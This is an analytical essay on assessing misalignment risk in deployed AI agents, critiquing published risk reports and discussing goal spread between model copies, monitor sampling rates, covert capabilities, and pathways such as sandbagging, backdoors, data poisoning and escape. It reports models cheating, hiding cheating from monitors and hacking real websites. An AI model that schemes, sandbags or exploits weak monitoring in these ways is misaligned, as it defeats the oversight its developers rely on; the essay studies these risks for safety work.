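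A model that emerges from training as a schemer has to deceive its evaluators throughout testing. Redwood Research argues that a model that becomes misaligned only after release has nothing to hide during testing, so this problem could arise in less capable systems. Its real-world example is the period when xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. Redwood still considers serious spread of misalignment quite unlikely in current models, which are poor at long-term planning and stealth.

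Risk reports often assess a model's motives before deployment and assume that those motives will last, so Redwood Research wants the reports to address the problem. It rejects the argument that the success of earlier deployments is reassuring, because a more capable model can do things its predecessors could not, and a copy with a harmful goal might not try to spread it until a good opportunity came.

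How far a goal spreads between copies of an AI system depends on how many others each affected copy passes it on to. If the average is 0.5, one case leads to two affected copies in total, counting the first. If it is 0.9, the total is 10. At 1 or above, the spread may have no natural limit. A company could therefore reduce the danger by keeping this average low, even if it couldn't prevent the first case or identify the goal.

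Experiments suggest that ideas can spread between AI agents, but that this is fairly easy to limit. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six an idea to spread while the others worked on a coding project. They checked whether the others had written the idea into their memory files as something they believed. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among copies of three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Ideas spread much less when they had to pass through an intermediary, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped them almost completely. The researchers had optimised the ideas to spread, so the results do not show how often ideas would spread without such optimisation.

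In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave four models personality questionnaires before and after games in which players could cooperate or betray each other. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave more antisocial answers after playing, especially if one opponent had been instructed to be malicious. The other two models changed less, and some of Qwen2.5's antisocial scores fell. Repeating the original instructions during the game often made the antisocial shift worse, while reminding a model of traits it had shown beforehand usually reduced it. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about goals, and nothing suggests that these changes outlast the conversation.

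A reader who replied to Redwood Research's post concluded that tests before release will always lag behind, so developers should track behaviour throughout deployment. A longer response, *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, proposes tests that place a model in the middle of work that has already gone wrong, to see whether the model continues, corrects or reports it. Early results in that response suggest that leading models sometimes continue such work.

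The post also describes a milder form of spread in UK AISI's cybersecurity incident. When an agent runs out of room for its working notes, it writes a summary and continues from that. The summaries seem to have carried false assumptions from one stage to the next. This gives some reason for optimism, because anything that spreads this way has to pass through text a developer could monitor. But monitoring every channel would take a lot of resources, and after a failure it might be hard to tell which copy started it.

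### When to reopen the question

The company needs a rule for deciding which changes matter. A fixed expiry date, like the four months that DeepMind allowed for its inability case, would miss a change made the next day. The following rule uses the record instead:

1. If the change can't have affected the agent's goal or how it behaves, keep the recorded probabilities. Update the losses and the menu, and recalculate the best option.
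2. If the change might have affected the goal, estimate the probability that it made a harmless agent power-seeking. Test again if that could push the total above the threshold.
3. If the change might have affected behaviour in some other way, repeat the tests whose results depend on it.

Agent A has a 0.23% probability of power-seeking and a threshold of 0.52%, so the company can skip new tests only if the chance that the change made it power-seeking is below about 0.30%. Published experiments alone can't show that a fine-tune is this safe. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on secure code, and all seven gave almost no misaligned answers. But if 35% of such fine-tunes went wrong, seven good ones in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The company may have other reasons to think that harmless data is safe.

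| Change | What may be out of date | What to do about agent A |
|---|---|---|
| New design for the website | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tighter permissions, enforced outside the model, with no loss of usefulness | Losses, which fall | Nothing, because deploying was already best |
| Tools that raise the possible loss to 5000, with the agent's instructions unchanged | Losses | Restrict it, or run a second password test |
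| The new monitor | Menu | Deploy it with the monitor |
| Fine-tuning on customers' code | Belief | Test again, with prompts like the new data |
| New version | Belief and losses | Test the new version and recalculate |
| New scaffold | Behaviour and losses | Test again inside the scaffold |
| Memory shared between copies | Belief and losses | Test running copies at intervals and monitor what they share |
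| Users who grant far more requests for access | Behaviour and losses | Test again with users who behave this way |
| Serious incident that no listed goal explains | Belief and the list of goals | Restrict it and investigate |

The list includes users because their replies can change how an agent behaves, as in the permissions example. Tighter permissions are the easiest case, but only if they are enforced outside the model. If the company tightens them by rewriting the agent's instructions, it has also changed the scaffold.

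The stakes determine how often a change in belief matters. If deploying a power-seeking agent could cause a loss of at most 30, deploying would be best however likely the agent was to be power-seeking, and the company could fine-tune it every day without testing its goal again. The company would still have to check after each fine-tune that the agent had not gained the skills to do more damage.

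## How do published risk reports group possible goals?

Since October 2025 Anthropic has published several reports on whether its AI models could help cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The company groups possible faults mainly by whether it would already have noticed them, and rarely by what goals a model might have. This makes the evidence easier to weigh, but it can separate faults that require the same decision and combine faults that require different ones.

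### From dangerous goals to unknown misalignment

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, summarised the company's first assessment, which covered the models it had deployed by summer 2025. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In the full report, Anthropic (2025) based its reassurance on the models' capabilities, their goals and propensities, how likely it was to detect misbehaviour, and the obstacles on each route to harm. It was less reassured about one-off actions, because monitors have only one chance to notice them.

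Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, distinguishes coherent misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. A model is coherently misaligned if it works towards some goal or set of preferences that its developer does not want. Its misalignment is context-dependent if it appears only in conditions so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss it. A heading in the report sums up the findings as "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Anthropic used the same two categories in its company-wide risk report in February 2026.

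The two categories overlap. The coding agent might coherently pursue power, for example, but only when it comes across an administrator's password. Anthropic still discussed coherent and context-dependent misalignment together in its April update on Claude Mythos Preview. It counted harm whether or not the model intended it, and assessed the model's alignment separately from the company's monitoring and security.

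In August Anthropic replaced these categories with ones that do not overlap, and renamed the threat from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It now classifies computations, meaning the processing a model does in a particular context, instead of whole models or their goals. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Under this definition, secret scheming is misaligned even if the output looks harmless, but an honest mistake is not.

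Three further distinctions do most of the work:

- Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it probably exists, and otherwise unknown.
- It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and otherwise context-dependent.
- It is severe if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe.

### How the August report breaks down expected harm

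The eight pathways are:

1. holding back effort across safety research, known as diffuse sandbagging
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. leaving back doors in code for future misaligned models
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. escaping from the company's computers and operating independently
6. running persistently inside the company without permission
7. undermining research at other large AI developers
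8. undermining decisions in major governments

METR (2026) lists the same pathways in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, so they stayed the same while the categories of misalignment changed.

For misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through these pathways, Anthropic divides the expected harm into three groups and adds them up. The contribution of each group is

likelihood × harm if it exists × share of that harm not mitigated

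| Group | Likelihood | Harm if it exists | Share not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, judged together with harm | Low, judged together with likelihood | Low |

Anthropic argues separately that there is little risk from other pathways or from misalignment that somebody has engineered on purpose.

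The likelihood of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has seen it. Anthropic rates the harm as low because it believes its models misbehaved in order to do well at their assigned task, and it has found no evidence of hidden misalignment. But it published this rating in August, before it had reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, in which Mythos 5 acted against real organisations. The rating therefore left out some of the most relevant evidence about known misalignment. Anthropic published its own analysis of the transcripts in October.

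The arguments about context-dependent misalignment resemble those about pervasive misalignment but are weaker, because rare misalignment produces less evidence. Anthropic adds that current models would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe.

The missing rating of how much harm pervasive misalignment would do matters because a very low likelihood is reassuring only if the harm is limited. In the running example, raising the possible loss from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cut the acceptable chance of power-seeking about a thousandfold. If the actual chance and the acceptable chance were both described as "very low", readers could not tell which was lower.

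For most reversible threats inside the company, the case for mitigation is a chain. A model would have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where the company monitors, the company would notice at least one, and it would then stop the harm. If each attempt has an independent chance d of detection, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's monitors covers all the extended-thinking output that most staff generate with the most common agent software, but the company samples only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At that rate, even a monitor that detected every bad action in its sample would have only a 2% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. The model would have to make about 1,500 attempts before the chance reached 95%.

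The argument is therefore best at ruling out goals that give a model a reason to try often in well-monitored places. A schemer that waits for one good opportunity could be pervasively misaligned and still make only one attempt. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic ran 141,006 evaluations with unintended internet access, including three in which models hacked real websites, and noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. This is direct evidence against assuming that the company would promptly notice a problem.

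### Why the argument depends on models being unable to hide

The claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities supports most of the others. Anthropic defines these capabilities as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. In its tests, models were poor at complex reasoning without writing it down, at keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving selectively.

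In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind also relied on a lack of stealth, but used it to argue that the model could not do severe harm. Anthropic mainly uses its models' lack of stealth to argue that finding no misalignment is good evidence that little exists. That evidence would be much weaker if the models could hide misalignment, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

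The factors in the formula are therefore connected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities:

| Covert capabilities | Probability | Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | Share of harm not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 0.1% | 40% |
| Strong | 10% | 2% | 100% |

Averaged over both cases, the chance of misalignment is 0.29% and the share of harm not mitigated is 46%. If the harm would be 1000, multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of 1.33. But the correct figure is

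0.9 × 0.001 × 0.4 × 1000 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 1 × 1000 = 2.36

Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer because misalignment is more likely in cases where mitigation fails. If pervasive misalignment exists and the company has not noticed it, there is a 69% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and an expected 81% of the harm is not mitigated.

Mowshowitz raises this objection to Anthropic's claim that it is somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that such misalignment would already have escaped the company's tests and monitors, so it is hard to see why they would work later. The objection seems right unless Anthropic has safeguards that do not depend on noticing the problem, such as strict limits on access.

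The evidence about covert capabilities also comes from tests, and a model could deliberately underperform on them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. Underperformance is less of a concern for abilities that developers would see in ordinary work, such as reasoning, because a model that hid them there would also be less useful.

### What earlier models can show

Anthropic gives four reasons to think that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It describes each of them more cautiously than the conclusion:

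- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments that deliberately train misaligned models suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of the current models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Several moderately strong reasons to think a model is not misaligned can add up to a very strong one, but only if they could not all fail together. As with repeated password tests, if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to produce all the same evidence, that evidence can lower the odds of misalignment by a factor of at most about 10.

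The argument from earlier models partly avoids this problem. Weaker models are less likely to have been able to hide, so their clean records are easier to trust. Anthropic then infers from the newer models' similar training that they are similar too. However, the gap in ability that makes the older models' records easier to trust is also a reason to doubt this inference. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

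In experiments, researchers were able to make models pervasively misaligned, but the resulting behaviour was not subtle. Anthropic infers from this that it would probably notice a naturally misaligned model, though it became less confident after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Misalignment that researchers plant may also be easier to notice than misalignment that survives a production process designed to remove it.

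In one experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. By Mowshowitz's account, the model often cheated when it had some notion of a grader, even in ways that its training had not covered. It cheated less when the task was presented as a test for cheating, and when told that somebody would check, it often tried to hide its cheating or get around its monitor. Without a grader, it seemed fairly well aligned. A single goal can therefore produce misbehaviour in some contexts and not in others, so context-dependent behaviour does not show that the underlying goal is narrow.

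### Do members of a group call for the same decision?

Anthropic's groups do not match verdict equivalence. The coding agent's possible goals would fall into them roughly as follows:

| Goal hypothesis | Group in the August report | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Not misaligned | Deploy |
| Style quirk | Not misaligned, unless it breaks the constitution | Deploy |
| Score-seeking that the company has seen | Known | Restrict |
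| Power-seeking that the company has seen | Known | Retrain |
| Power-seeking that affects most of its work | Unknown, severe and pervasive | Retrain |
| Power-seeking only when it is confident nobody will notice | Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Retrain |

Goals in the known group can call for different options. The goals in the last two rows are in different groups even though they call for the same option. Discovering a goal also moves it from an unknown group to the known one, although the goal itself hasn't changed.

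Mowshowitz objects that a model could be misaligned specifically when it is confident that it is not in a test, or when it believes it has a lot to gain. Context-dependent misalignment could then be as dangerous as the pervasive kind, or more so. This is a good objection to treating it as milder, but a weaker one to estimating it separately, because the two kinds require different evidence. Ordinary tests should reveal a fault that affects most of a model's work, but evaluators have to search for the conditions that trigger a rare one.

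The distinction can also affect which option is best when the developer can run a trial. Before using Model 2 widely, Anthropic deployed it in a few places inside the company with better controls. Such a trial would probably expose pervasive misalignment in a model that could not hide it, but it would reveal little about misalignment that appears only in situations the trial does not include.

A developer that estimates the probability of each group separately has to add the probabilities before deciding. Suppose the coding agent has a 0.2% chance of pervasive power-seeking and a 0.4% chance of the context-dependent kind, and that either would cause damage of 1000 if the company deployed it. Each probability is below the 0.52% threshold, but the total of 0.6% is above it, so the company should restrict the agent.

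The eight pathways come closer to grouping faults by decision, because they suggest different safeguards. Checking labels by hand would help against a model that poisons training data, and tighter control of the network weights would help against one that tries to escape. Neither safeguard requires the company to know why the model would misbehave. The pathways can also cover goals nobody has thought of, as long as those goals lead to harm in one of the listed ways.

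Mowshowitz argues that showing how Anthropic would handle the eight listed threats is weak evidence of how it would handle a ninth, because it designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. The eight threats would be better evidence about unlisted ones if Anthropic had thought of them only after building the safeguards. Mowshowitz also thinks the report gives too little attention to harm that is a side effect of a model pursuing something else. Anthropic's definition counts such harm if a misaligned computation caused it, but a list of pathways that sound deliberate might still lead a company to overlook it.

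### Where the goal still matters

When Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment, it never tries to determine whether the model might be a schemer, be a fitness-seeker or just have a collection of bad habits. If its tests could rule out all three equally well, it would have no reason to distinguish them. But its argument about mitigation depends on the difference, because a fitness-seeker that cares only about its current reward might misbehave often and leave many traces, whereas a schemer could wait to misbehave.

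The difference could also affect monitoring, because the monitors are Claude models too. If Redwood Research is right that influence-seekers are less likely than reward-seekers to report another copy, a developer that relies on one model to watch another needs to distinguish these goals, even if it would retrain a model with either.

Anthropic has to consider why its models misbehaved, because its low rating for known misalignment depends partly on the answer. When a model breaks into a computer to finish a task, the company can expect the behaviour to stop once the task is done, but it might continue if the model was using the task as an excuse to gain access. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic is too confident that the actions served only the task. In August, Anthropic listed motivated reasoning as one of the causes of the incidents, so the reasons a model writes down may not be enough to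 establish why it acted.

The company also looks for one specific goal, power-seeking, during training. It has a Mythos model examine the reinforcement-learning environments and identify any that reward gaining power or resources, pursuing open-ended objectives, or having as much influence on the world as possible. This could reveal a cause of power-seeking before any misbehaviour occurs. But as Mowshowitz notes, the check assumes that models complete the tasks in the intended way. An environment that looks harmless could still reward power-seeking if the task can't be completed honestly and the model finds another way to score.

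### The change from "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic described the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. The summary of the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first listed the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the card. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported.

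The August rating did not follow from the claims themselves. Anthropic thought that they probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. This is a reasonable way to respond to a surprise. If e is the probability that the argument is badly flawed, then

overall probability = (1 − e) × probability if the argument is sound + e × probability if it is flawed

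Suppose the chance of severe misalignment is 0.05% if the argument is sound and 2% if it is flawed. Raising e from 5% to 20% would raise the overall probability from 0.15% to 0.44%, even if no claim in the argument changed. The coding company would still deploy its agent at 0.44%. If e were 25%, the probability would be 0.54%, and the company would restrict the agent.

Words such as "low" cannot show which side of a threshold a risk is on. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic defines them strictly, and he would lean towards calling the risk "medium". He also notes that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could not have been "very low" whatever Anthropic concluded about the other risks. This follows if the words describe amounts on a single scale, because adding a risk can't reduce the total.

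### What the outside reviews could check

METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic intended its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to also cover future models within a stated scope, so the judgment under review depends partly on how similar the models are. For Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but says that more analysis would improve some parts.

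Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review of the August section on misalignment as relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced broader access for independent evaluators. Reviewers with only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its claims and whether its groups of possible goals leave anything out, but they cannot check for themselves the most important claim, which is about whether the models were hiding something.

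A test of the safeguards provides more direct evidence. A METR staff member looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is only partly reassuring, because the known weaknesses include simple ways to disable monitoring. Anthropic reports that its models did not mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. The models may not know about them, or may have deliberately left them out, if they can hide what they know.

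### How Google divides the same judgment

Under Google's 2026 safety framework, a model's goals can matter only once the model reaches a set level of situational awareness and stealth. Google can therefore treat all the goals a weaker model might have as one group, and has to divide that group only if the model becomes more capable.

Anthropic asks about misalignment from the beginning, so it has to justify a probability for each group even when its models may be too weak to do much harm. But it already has an estimate to revise when a model's abilities improve. A developer following Google's approach needs to know when its model has crossed the threshold, which would be hard to establish if the model could hide its abilities. METR also avoids a general judgment about goals, by assessing the risk of a single outcome. In its pilot study of agents used inside AI companies, that outcome was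 a rogue deployment, which is close to the sixth of Anthropic's pathways.
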